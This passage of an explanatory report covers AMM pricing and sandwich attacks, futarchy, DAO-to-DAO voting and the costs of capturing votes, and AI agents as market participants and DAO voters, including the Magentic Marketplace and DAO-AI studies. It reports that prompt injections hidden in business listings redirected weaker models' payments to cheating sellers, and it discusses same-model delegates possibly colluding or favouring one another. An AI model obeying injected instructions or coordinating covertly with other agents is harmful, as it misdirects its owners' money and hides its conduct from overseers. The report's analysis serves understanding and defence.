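The first ALD costs about $1, but each one costs more than the last, and after the trade the price is 1,111/900, or about $1.23. A 0.30% fee would raise the bill from $111.11 to about $111.45. The size of the pool matters much more:

| ALD bought | Cost with 1,000 of each token | Cost with 10,000 of each token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.10 | $10.01 |
| 100 | $111.11 | $101.01 |
| 500 | $1,000.00 | $526.32 |

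The formula uses no outside information, so the pool depends on traders to keep its price in line with other markets. If ALD sells for $1.10 elsewhere and the pool still has 1,000 of each token, an agent can buy 46.5 ALD from the pool for $48.81 and resell them for $51.19. The purchase raises the pool's price to $1.10, which ends the opportunity. Other agents can then use the new price without knowing what caused it. The agent's $2.38 profit comes at the expense of the liquidity providers, whose pool sold ALD below the market price. Fees compensate them for such losses, so a cut in their share of the fee, as in UNIfication, might drive some of them away.

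The same formula lets traders exploit an agent that reveals its plans too early. Pending transactions on a public blockchain are usually visible before they take effect, and Algithami warns that agents should treat the public queue as hostile. In a "sandwich" attack, a trader buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it. Suppose the victim is about to buy 100 ALD from the smaller pool. The attacker first buys 50 ALD for $52.63. The victim's purchase now costs $123.84, and the attacker then sells its 50 ALD for $65.36, making a profit of $12.73, the same amount the victim overpaid. The victim can limit the damage by setting a maximum price above which its transaction fails, but a tight limit also makes the purchase more likely to fail even when there is no attack.

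### Decision markets

A DAO can also use prices to choose between proposals. In a decision market, or futarchy, traders bet on a measure of success under each option, and the DAO adopts the option with the higher price. Suppose Alder is considering a grant to a developer and uses the price of ALD as its measure of success.

1. Alder opens two markets in ALD, one for the case where the grant passes and one for the case where it fails.
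2. A trader who thinks the grant will raise ALD's value buys in the "pass" market or sells in the "fail" market.
3. At the deadline, ALD trades at $5.20 in the "pass" market and $5.00 in the "fail" market, so Alder pays the grant.
4. Trades in the "pass" market become final. Alder cancels trades in the "fail" market and returns the stakes.

Traders who are right about the grant make money, so people with relevant knowledge have a reason to take part even if they own few tokens. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a good record of accuracy, and suggests that futarchy may produce better decisions than voting in some cases.

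In MetaDAO, for example, members discuss proposals on the chat platform Discord, and a market then prices the DAO's token under the competing outcomes. A case study in *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) praises this market for rewarding proposals that raise the token's value, and concludes that MetaDAO largely meets its criteria for a viable DAO. It also finds that because members rely on accepted proposals, they respond more slowly to urgent problems and have less freedom to try things. One commenter quoted in the study recommends shaming people who create markets without prior discussion, so MetaDAO still needed social norms to control its agenda. The study assesses MetaDAO's design, but only a comparison of results could show whether its markets choose better than token votes.

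The choice of measure may be the most serious difficulty. A market on the price of UNI would have reflected UNIfication's benefit to token holders, but it would have reflected the liquidity providers' loss only as far as their departure lowered that price. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* makes the related point that a handful of people may set the terms of the market, even if the DAO approves those terms in a routine vote.

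A thinly traded market is cheap to manipulate. If the "pass" market is a constant-product pool with 1,000 ALD and $5,000, a buyer needs only about $244 to raise the price by 10%, and gets ALD worth nearly as much in return. Someone seeking a $100,000 grant could easily afford this. Other traders can profit by selling at the inflated price, so manipulation should fail if enough of them notice and have money to trade. Averaging the price over several days gives them more time to do so.

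The prices can also mislead members who treat them as advice and make the final choice themselves. Suppose the members would buy insurance only after hearing privately of a bug. Traders would then pay less for ALD in the market where Alder buys insurance, because the purchase would signal a bug. The low price would make insurance look like a bad choice even though it might be worth buying. Basing the decision only on the prices at a fixed time avoids most of this problem, but members could then no longer reject a manipulated result.

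### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

The mechanisms above depend on agents comparing their options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using a simulated market built at Microsoft. The smaller version had 33 customer agents and 99 business agents, and the larger had 100 and 300. The businesses were imaginary Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer agent might have to find a restaurant that served a particular dish and had outdoor seating and live music. It could search the listings, question businesses, receive offers and pay.

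An order had value to the customer only if it met every requirement. Bansal and colleagues set this value at twice the average price of the items, and measured welfare as the total value of successful orders minus everything customers spent. A customer that bought the wrong meal therefore lost the full price.

With an ordinary text search, the leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than picking at random among restaurants with the right menu. They also did better than picking the cheapest of those restaurants without checking its amenities, so their conversations with the businesses were useful. When the program gave each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible welfare.

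In the larger restaurant market, welfare fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited for a second offer. They accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was about 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). These rates don't measure how much the habit harms the agents, since an agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But businesses may spend money on faster replies instead of improving their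 prices or service. A marketplace could remove much of the advantage by collecting offers until a deadline and releasing them together.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. The tactics included fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which hides instructions to the AI in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted them but had some trouble with the strongest injection. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and injections often redirected all of their payments to the cheating businesses. A market could contain both resistant and easily fooled agents, so average welfare might look high while the owners of the weaker agents lost heavily.

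Nobody appears to have rerun the Magentic experiments with newer models, so it is unclear whether the bias towards early offers persists. In Kireyev's hotel study, five of the 28 models picked the first option listed in 88% to 100% of cases, but all five were small open models, and position in a list is different from order of arrival. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers, and measures how large a price premium a marketing cue can offset. Better models may resist crude tricks, but sellers have better models too. *Toolflation* (2026) studies current models on both sides of a market, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol buying software tools. According to its title, the seller agents distorted these markets by spontaneously tailoring their offerings to AI buyers.

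### How open an agent economy should be

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what should happen as such markets grow and connect. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People may design such an economy, or it may emerge as they adopt agents. It is permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to produce an unplanned and highly permeable agent economy.

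One proposal is to partly insulate agent markets from the human economy. A fully isolated agent economy would be useless, because agents need to buy things that people want. But with no barriers, a crash among agents could spread to human markets before anyone could respond. The precedent cited is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with rules and some human oversight when people exchange it for ordinary money. Riskier sectors might have to test their agents in a closed market first.

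A separate currency could also make bargaining fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An auction passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. The first user's agent buys computing time for 60, and the second user's agent buys a dataset for 40. The auction passes if the first user does not prefer the dataset plus 60 credits, and the second does not prefer the computing time plus 40.

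Communities could issue currencies that reward agents for work on a public goal, such as running a campus energy grid efficiently. To help strangers trade, a marketplace could sign a digital record of a seller's completed deals. Later buyers could check this record, but they would have to trust the marketplace that signed it.

Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Equal budgets do not produce equal results if some agents bid better. Project Deal supports this concern, since everyone had $100 but the people with Opus got better prices. The auctions would also ignore people who have no agent or do not want one. Public goals are hard to define, and an agent may learn to earn the reward without achieving the goal. Some things people value may not belong in a market.

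Equal budgets also require a way to count people, which Moltbook lacked. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood, which links an account to a unique human through a method such as an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. This would stop one owner from claiming several budgets, but people would have to give up some privacy or depend on others to vouch for them.

The exchange rules are harder to set. If people can freely buy the agents' currency with dollars, the rich can top up their budgets, so budgets are no longer equal. Free exchange also weakens the barrier against crashes. But if exchange is tightly restricted, agents have a reason to trade outside the system. Alder's and Cedar's agents, for example, could pay each other in ether.

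DAOs are already highly permeable, since their governance tokens trade for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable an economy is. If Birch alone restricted its agents to an insulated currency, it would give up trades that Alder and Cedar could still make, and Birch's collateral would still lose value if the price of ALD crashed.

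## How one DAO votes in another

DAOs affect one another through votes as well as prices. When one DAO votes in another, it is called metagovernance. The documented cases come from DAOs run by people, but the same voting rules would apply to an AI agent in charge of a treasury.

### Four ways to gain votes

*The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2026) describes four ways for one DAO to gain votes in another. The simplest is to hold the other DAO's tokens. A DAO can buy them on the open market, swap some of its own tokens for them, or earn them by supplying liquidity.

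Some DAOs count votes only from tokens that the holder has locked for a set period. The holder can't sell during that time, so it has a reason to care what happens after the vote. The exchange Curve has this rule, which has also led to a market where others pay holders for their votes.

A DAO can also receive delegated votes from people who keep their tokens. Lloyd and colleagues consider this rare, although one of their case studies depends on it. More often, a DAO lends its votes to a professional delegate. Finally, a DAO can win a seat on another DAO's elected council. One seat out of seven gives it a seventh of the council's votes, even if it owns no tokens.

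### How a debate turns into a single vote

Index Coop is a DAO that offers index funds made up of tokens. Its main fund, the DeFi Pulse Index (DPI), contains the governance tokens of several financial protocols, and Index Coop lets holders of its own token, INDEX, decide how those tokens vote. Index Coop's *Meta-Governance* gives the procedure:

1. Another DAO, such as the lending protocol Aave, opens a vote.
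2. Index Coop copies the proposal to its own Snapshot page.
3. INDEX holders vote there, and their vote closes 24 hours before Aave's.
4. If enough INDEX holders have voted to meet a 5% quorum, Index Coop casts all of the fund's AAVE tokens for the winning side.
5. If the vote misses the quorum, an elected committee of five decides.

Index Coop votes from a multi-signature wallet, a contract that acts only when a set number of its owners have signed. Aave's record therefore shows one address casting one large vote, even if INDEX holders split 51 to 49. To learn that the decision was close, or that five committee members made it, a reader would have to work out who owns the wallet and then find the right page on another site.

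A vote in one DAO can depend on votes in two others. *Discussion*, a thread on Index Coop's forum, describes a chain that began with Fei, the issuer of a stablecoin (a token meant to keep a steady price). Holders of Fei's token, TRIBE, voted on how Fei should vote with its INDEX tokens. The INDEX vote then decided how the fund would use its AAVE tokens to vote on listing another stablecoin, FRAX. A TRIBE holder's view had to win both of the earlier votes before it could count in Aave.

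### Counting the links

Lloyd and colleagues searched for such votes by working backwards from the contracts that record voting power. When somebody votes on-chain, the DAO's governance contract usually calls the token contract to check how many tokens the voter has. Their program lists every contract that has made such calls, keeps those whose logs refer to votes or proposals, and picks the one that made the most calls. It then reads that contract's voting log and keeps only the voters whose address is a contract, because groups often vote through multi-signature wallets. The names come from labels on Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum addresses. A similar search covers votes on Snapshot.

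One study started with 16 DAOs, followed the links outwards and found 72 relationships among 61 organisations. It describes these organisations as DAOs, but the one that voted in the most others was GFX Labs, a research and development company.

The method worked from start to finish for 11 of the 18 DAOs tested, or 61%, which doesn't mean it found 61% of all relationships. In five of the seven failures, the program found a Snapshot page but could not extract any votes by contracts, and there may have been none. Identifying voters was a bigger problem. Of the 663 contracts that had taken part in governance in the first 16 DAOs, Etherscan's labels identified only 42. The program would also miss a DAO that votes from an ordinary wallet. The true number of relationships is therefore probably well above 72, although many of the unlabelled contracts may belong to individuals.

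Their on-chain data end in October 2023 because the 2026 text is a preprint of a 2024 conference paper. More recent publications do little to update the count. In *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025), Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues examined 15 governance tokens and found 35 pairs that shared more holders than chance would predict. A pair's shared holders owned up to 34% of supply, averaged across the two tokens, and institutions had most of that influence in most pairs. But these data cover holdings, not votes, and end in June 2022.

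Born, Gati and colleagues, in *Who to regulate?*, tried to identify the top voters in Aave, Uniswap and two other protocols by hand. In their later sample, ending in May 2023, they traced one of 50 voters to another protocol and could not identify 23. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, use data from September 2025 but study the concentration of power within each DAO. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of DAO-to-DAO votes.

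### Liquity, Blockchain at Berkeley and Index Coop

In 2022 Liquity, a lending protocol, wanted its stablecoin listed on a version of Aave for vetted customers. The idea got 94% approval in an off-chain vote in July. On 16 August somebody delegated 100,000 AAVE to a Liquity contract. Nine days later the contract submitted the binding proposal and voted for it, and it passed. Lloyd and colleagues put Liquity's share at 17% of the total voting power. This must mean 17% of the votes cast, because 100,000 is only 0.6% of the 16 million AAVE. Turnout was therefore a little under 4%.

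Liquity raised concern by gaining so much voting power so quickly for its own benefit. But the listing already had wide support, which makes the case less alarming. According to Tally, a platform for DAO votes, Aave in 2021 required 80,000 AAVE, or 0.5% of all tokens, to submit a proposal. If the rule was still in force, Liquity may have needed the delegation mainly to submit its proposal.

Blockchain at Berkeley, a student organisation, has voted 70 times across Aave, Compound and Uniswap, and its votes made up almost 6% of the total on an average proposal. In April 2022 Compound, a lending protocol, rejected a plan to replace its rewards programme by 499,849 votes to 492,678. The students cast 50,007 votes against, about seven times the margin, so the plan would have passed without them. The same is true of any other opponent with more than 7,171 votes. It is more troubling that two of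 the eleven owners of the students' wallet can authorise a vote, and no public document explains how the owners reach agreement.

Index Coop has been active in four DAOs:

| DAO | Index Coop proposals that mention it | Votes Index Coop cast there |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 669 | 120 |
| Compound | 179 | 32 |
| Uniswap | 114 | 2 |
| Balancer | 33 | 4 |

The first column overstates Index Coop's activity because some proposals mention a DAO without concerning a vote there, and others cover preliminary stages. Lloyd and colleagues add that when a vote at Index Coop misses the quorum, Index Coop casts no vote in the other DAO, though this may describe the period before the committee took over such cases. The second column still shows 158 votes for which the main debate may have taken place on Index Coop's page.

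### Controlling one DAO through another

Anyone who wins a vote at Index Coop directs its whole block of AAVE, so buying INDEX can be a cheap way to gain votes in Aave. Fei used this in 2021, when it wanted Aave to list its stablecoin. In a preliminary Aave vote, 50.19% had favoured the listing and the rest had wanted more discussion. According to Index Coop's *Levered Metagovernance FEI and INDEX*, Fei had bought $4 million of INDEX, while the DPI fund held $36 million of AAVE. INDEX holders voted 99.7% in favour of supporting the listing. The fund's block then supplied about 22% of the "yes" votes in Aave, and the proposal passed.

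Fei thus had $9 of AAVE votes on its side for every dollar it had spent on INDEX. But its proposal got 99.7% support in the INDEX vote, so it might have won without owning any INDEX. Fei had also improved its offer to Aave, for instance by adding $25 million to the planned lending pool. Index Coop stands to gain from the story, which ends by inviting readers to buy INDEX.

Others saw the same opportunity. *Prioritize INDEX tokens for bond approval for widespread DeFi bluechip meta-governance power*, an undated pitch to a DAO called LOBI, claimed that $1.8 million of INDEX could control $150 million of votes in other protocols. INDEX votes rarely reached the 5% quorum, so LOBI would meet it with its own tokens alone. The plan would have failed whenever enough other INDEX holders voted against LOBI.

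We can use the earlier example to work out how much such a route might save. Cedar, the investment fund, owns 8% of Alder's tokens. Suppose Cedar's own tokens are worth $200 million in total and Alder's are worth $1 billion. Turnout has fallen to 10% in Cedar and 12% in Alder, and Alder's 12% includes Cedar's 8%. A buyer wants to decide Alder's votes and expects every current voter to oppose them.

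- **Directly in Alder:** Current voters cast 12% of the tokens, so the buyer needs slightly more than that, or about $120 million of ALD.
- **Through Cedar:** Current voters cast 10% of Cedar's tokens, so the buyer needs about $20 million of them. Cedar then casts its entire 8% of ALD as the buyer wishes, which is two thirds of the votes in Alder.

Going through Cedar costs a sixth as much as buying ALD directly, partly because it switches Cedar's votes from opposing the buyer to supporting them. A direct buyer has to outvote Cedar's 8% as well as the 4% that everyone else casts. If Cedar abstained, a direct buyer would need about $40 million of ALD, and going through Cedar would only halve the cost.

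Cedar can decide the vote alone only if

h / t > 1/2

where h is its share of Alder's tokens and t is Alder's turnout. With h at 8%, turnout has to stay below 16%. At the 20% turnout in the original example, Cedar had 40% of the votes and needed the shared delegate's help.

The turnout figures are realistic. Compound's vote on its rewards programme drew about 10% of all its tokens. Many DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting, and Pahari and colleagues found that holders had registered only 19.2% of Uniswap's tokens and 4.1% of tokens in ENS, a naming service. DL News reports that median participation fell in five of six large DAOs in 2025. Cedar's 8% stake is less typical, since Liquity needed only 0.6% of AAVE to have a noticeable effect.

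The costs also depend on the assumptions that the price stays constant, the sellers don't vote, and nobody reacts. Large purchases usually push the price up. Suppose the buyer uses a constant-product pool that holds a fifth of Cedar's tokens, worth $40 million, and $40 million in dollars. Buying half of those tokens would cost $40 million, twice the estimate. Fei could not find enough INDEX on the open market and had to negotiate with an early investor.

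The attack is cheaper if the sellers are voters, because each purchase also removes an opposing vote. The buyer then needs about 5% of Cedar's tokens, or $10 million. Buying from voters would also halve the cost of the direct route.

Other ALD holders or Cedar's own members seem most likely to stop the buyer. If holders of another 4% of ALD voted, Cedar's share of the votes cast could fall to half, short of a majority. Cedar's members could vote in larger numbers or sell the ALD, if they noticed in time.

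Cedar could also split its votes in proportion to its members' views instead of casting them as a block. The buyer would then control only half of Cedar's 8%, which would be a third of the votes cast in Alder, and would lose. This may be the simplest defence, although it would reduce Cedar's influence even when nobody was attacking.

The indirect buyer also has less to lose from a bad decision. If a vote lowers the price of ALD by 10%, someone who holds $120 million of it loses $12 million. Cedar loses $8 million on its stake, and a buyer who owns a tenth of Cedar bears about $0.8 million of that. If the vote gave a $5 million grant to the buyer's own company, the buyer would profit by voting through Cedar but not by owning ALD directly.

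### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Supporters of metagovernance often compare it to large fund managers voting on behalf of their investors. HackerNoon's *Introduction to Index Coop Metagovernance* notes that BlackRock has more than 50 people for this work, and that Vanguard's team voted on 168,000 proposals in 2020. People who buy an index fund rarely want to study every proposal, so without Index Coop their tokens might not be used to vote at all.

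However, INDEX holders make the decision, and they need not own any of the fund. Index Coop therefore votes with passive investors' tokens without necessarily representing those investors, who bear the loss if the vote harms Aave.

Expertise is a better argument for letting one DAO vote in another. A lending DAO probably understands collateral better than most people who own AAVE, and a DAO whose products depend on Aave has good reason to want Aave to be safe. Lloyd and colleagues also cite research by Rossello on strategic votes in DAOs, which found that large holders tended to increase a token's value if they could not decide votes alone and to reduce it if they could. If this carries over to DAOs as voters, Cedar would be a better influence on Alder with 40% of the votes than with two thirds.

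But the organisation that knows most about lending may be a competitor, as when Liquity, a lender, voted on a listing in Aave, another lender. Eisermann and colleagues found that the shared holders of two tokens usually have much more influence over one than the other, and they warn that this could encourage favouritism when the two protocols compete. However, they studied holdings. They also cite earlier work that found limited evidence of project owners and developers exerting influence in competing DAOs. The conflicts of interest are real, but there is little evidence so far of how much harm they do.

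Delegates can have the same conflicts even when no DAO owns another's tokens. DeepDAO's *Top delegates and their interconnections* reports that many leading delegates are active in several DAOs, which may help those DAOs work together but could also divide the delegates' loyalties. Such delegates can have a lot of power. Born and colleagues found that most top voters were delegates, and that Uniswap's top 18 voters controlled 14.3% of the circulating supply.

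Votes that a DAO delegates to another organisation may go unused. Lloyd and colleagues identified 38 cases of such delegation, and only 16 of those delegates had ever voted.

A rule that delegates must disclose their interests is hard to enforce if nobody knows who controls a wallet. *Post-Mortem*, a post on Aave's forum about a vote on conflicts of interest, alleges that a cluster of linked wallets voted as a bloc and that standard tools could not show who controlled them. The post covers only Aave and acknowledges that the arrangement may have been a security precaution, but a group that wanted to hide its votes could do the same in several DAOs at once.

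## AI agents as voters and delegates

Many token holders don't vote, because reading proposals takes hours and a small holding rarely changes the result. An AI agent can read every proposal quickly, so several projects have tried to raise turnout with agents. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the token holder.

### From adviser to voter

An AI adviser leaves the vote to a human. Ballandies and colleagues describe software that summarises a proposal and recommends a vote for each kind of stakeholder, and other tools that warn when a proposal's code doesn't match its description. Voters can ignore the advice, but if most of them follow the same adviser, its mistakes do as much damage as if it had cast their votes itself.

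A personal agent votes on its owner's behalf. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in February 2026 that such agents infer what their owners want. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, calls its version a "digital twin". *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a blog post, describes NEAR's plan to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an AI chief executive. NEAR's governance body, House of Stake, is operating, but the post does not report how many votes agents have cast.

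*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes removing people from the decision. In its final stage, the DAO creates an agent for each group of stakeholders, the agents score a proposal against weighted criteria, and the DAO accepts the combined score as its decision. The paper calls this unbiased, but agents with different roles can share the biases of the model they run on.

In the fourth design, a DAO lends tokens from its treasury to a pool of agents, each with a human owner. The agents vote among themselves, and the pool then casts all its tokens for the winning side. Event Horizon's pool in Arbitrum is the best-documented example.

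*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found usable descriptions for 750 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, and only 10 of them described agents taking part in governance. The projects wrote these descriptions themselves, so even fewer may have agents that cast binding votes.

### Event Horizon's pool

In September 2024, Arbitrum lent Event Horizon 7 million ARB for one year to give small holders a reason to vote. The pool would always vote with all its tokens, so each participant would have more influence when fewer people voted. Event Horizon had hoped for over 2,600 voters, but it acknowledged in its updates on Arbitrum's forum that only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months (Event Horizon, 2024), so each directed roughly half a million ARB.

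Event Horizon then moved all voting to AI agents. Setting one up took a two-minute chat, and the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks.

The change was partly a response to a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Event Horizon could now read users' chats with their agents, block suspicious internet addresses and freeze groups of agents. It accepted that this centralised the pool. It also offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it.

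Some delegates objected that Arbitrum had approved a plan to bring in people but never the switch to AI. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave the DAO three options: keep the delegation, cut it to 100,000 ARB, or end it. The pool was then Arbitrum's 19th-largest delegate.

The main argument for keeping the delegation was that its votes helped proposals reach the quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs. Arbitrum was considering lowering the quorum for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5%, and one delegate estimated that losing the pool's votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. Brook, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, replied that the 7 million ARB did not seem to have been decisive in past votes. The option to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB won, and according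 to an update in the same thread, the committee holding the tokens began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

The agents kept voting for some months. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury* records 317 votes for and 64 against in autumn 2025, a total of 381. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation* has 384 votes in October. Such steady totals are consistent with automatic voting. But Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio* has only two votes in March 2026, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) has none in April. The records contain no explanation, but a fault or shutdown in the shared software seems more likely than hundreds of people losing interest at once.

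Some accounts exaggerate what the agents did. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* credits over 200 agents with handling $204 million in votes. Event Horizon had reported the $204 million in October 2024, before it had any voting agents, and only $56.8 million of it related to Arbitrum. The post also says the project ended because the delegation expired, and omits the cut in June 2025.

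Event Horizon's own totals add up voting power across proposals, so they can count the same tokens many times. On Uniswap's forum, it claims over $500 million in voting power across about 700 proposals in nine DAOs, or an average of roughly $0.7 million per proposal.

Other governance tools have also closed. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that x23.ai, which summarised proposals for 29 DAOs, shut down in September 2025 and that Tally followed in March 2026. The post attributes the closures mostly to a lack of paying customers, so they are weak evidence of how well AI performs in governance.

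### DAO-AI: 3,383 simulated votes

Event Horizon does not appear to have published a test of whether its agents voted as their owners would have. Capponi and colleagues instead tested how often an AI voter agrees with the DAO. They ran their system, DAO-AI, on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Arbitrum and Uniswap. It collected each proposal's text along with forum comments, voting patterns and market data. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth.

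Capponi and colleagues measured alignment in two ways. Token alignment is the share of voting power that backed the AI's choice, and headcount alignment is the share of voters who backed it. If four of ten voters, with 80% of the tokens, vote yes, an AI that chose yes would score 0.8 on token alignment and 0.4 on headcount alignment. DAO-AI averaged 0.91 on both.

Its choice also matched the final outcome for 92.5% of proposals, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This 16-point lead is misleading, because the human figure is an average over voters, who took part in different proposals. The results by type of proposal show a smaller gap:

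| Type of proposal | Number | Humans agreed with outcome | AI agreed with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way vote, proposes a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two-way vote, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, proposes a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human figures average about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, and the AI's lead shrinks to about four points. Most of the agreement comes from the first row, where voters rarely disagree. An agent that approved every proposed change might do nearly as well there, but Capponi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

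The AI did much worse on contested proposals, defined as those where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. It matched the outcome in 54.2% of these 156 cases. Among the 118 two-way votes, it matched 58.1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The winning option in contested proposals had only 37% of the voting power on average, which is oddly low given that most were two-way votes. Abstentions could explain some of this, but some vote records may be incomplete.

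The agent had access to information that could have given away the result. In the main test, it saw the tallies up to the final stage of voting. Some of its measures of voting patterns use the winner's total, which can't be calculated without knowing who won. Its market data covered the three days before and the three days after the vote. The instructions limited forum comments to those posted before voting ended, but did not limit prices in the same way.

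Capponi and colleagues therefore tested the agent again with only the information available when each proposal opened. Agreement fell slightly, to 91.7%, and the agent changed its choice on 134 proposals. The tallies and later data thus explain little of the agreement, and the many one-sided votes probably explain much more. However, this test can't rule out that the model had read about some of the older votes during training.

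The price data are a bigger problem for the claim that the agent's choices made economic sense. Capponi and colleagues point out that token prices rose after the agent's choices about as often as after the DAOs' own decisions. For most types of proposal, both figures were between 46% and 52%, so neither the agent nor the DAOs did much better than chance. The two figures could hardly have differed much, since the agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time. The later prices also can't be used to test the agent's judgement if it had already seen them.

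### Why 1,000 agents may be worth five

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent a DAO's members better than 10 people voting for themselves. This is a good argument if the agents' mistakes are independent and so tend to cancel out. But agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are n votes, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

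σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would vary as much:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2, m is about 5. Adding agents barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

Now suppose each agent has a 60% chance of voting the right way. If the agents are independent, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so it stays close to 60% and the majority is almost never wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the share often falls below half. A majority of five independent voters would be wrong 32% of the time, only slightly less often than a single agent, which is wrong 40% of the time.

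Agents can also make mistakes about their owners' views that favour the same side. In a vote where 520 owners oppose a proposal for new spending and 480 support it, if 5% of agents get their owner's view wrong at random, the proposal still fails, by about 518 to 482. But if the agents' model tends to favour new spending, only agents whose owners oppose the proposal might make mistakes. If 26 of those 520 agents wrongly vote for it, it passes by 506 to 494, even though over 97% of all the agents voted as their owners wanted.

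The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured it for DAO votes. The best evidence that different models share errors comes from other settings. In Microsoft's simulated market, models from several companies tended to take the first offer, so using several models would not have removed that bias. But the models in Kireyev's hotel study made very different choices, so mixing models should help with some errors.

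Event Horizon's records are harder to interpret. Its agents backed a programme of community events by 78 votes to 12 and a separate grants programme by 79 to 17. According to Event Horizon, many opponents of each plan said it would do too little for ARB's value or revenue in the short term. These agents may have shared a bias, or their owners may have had the same priorities. The agents didn't always vote alike, though. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV*, a council election, shows 385 votes spread over six candidates, with 39.5% for the leader.

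### Matching votes without collusion

Shared errors can also make agents in different DAOs look as if they were working together. Suppose three DAOs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each appoint an AI delegate, and all three delegates run on the same model. A company sends each DAO a nearly identical proposal to buy its insurance. The model gives too much weight to the company's security audit, so all three delegates vote yes. The DAOs make the same bad purchase even though their delegates never communicated.

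Counting how often delegates agree is a poor test for collusion. If two delegates each support 90% of proposals and decide independently, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Contested votes are more informative because agreement by chance is less common on them.

An observer could also give the same model each proposal separately, with no information about the other delegates. If the model reproduces their votes, sharing it is enough to explain why the delegates vote alike. Collusion becomes more plausible if the delegates repeatedly depart from the model's votes in ways that help each other. For example, Birch's delegate might support a grant to Cedar that the model alone would reject, and Cedar's delegate might later do the same for Birch. A deliberate coalition may also leave evidence such as payments.

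A DAO could run another test by hiding votes until the poll closes. This should disrupt delegates that coordinate by watching each other's votes, but not those that agree only because they share a model.

None of these tests is conclusive. An observer needs to know the model version and the delegate's private instructions, which may contain the agreement itself. The same model can give different answers to the same question. Two copies might also favour each other because each predicts that the other will reason the same way, so even a copy tested alone could produce the suspicious votes.

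### What the extra turnout is worth

Agents that vote every time make it easier to reach a quorum. In Arbitrum, one delegate who was initially sceptical of AI voting wanted to leave the pool's 7 million ARB in place for this reason. But a quorum is meant to show that enough members care about a proposal, and automatic votes weaken that signal. The value of the extra votes also depends on the proposal. DAO-AI agreed with voters most on one-sided proposals, where more votes would seldom change the outcome, and its record on close votes gives little reason to trust it with them.

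A pool also concentrates power, because a few agents can change how the whole block votes. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* shows 187 votes against a plan to pay active delegates, 173 for it and 11 abstentions. Eight agents switching sides, or fifteen new ones voting in favour, would have reversed the result. Arbitrum had taken back most of the pool's tokens by then, but with the original 7 million ARB, those few agents could have swung one of the DAO's 20 largest blocks of votes.

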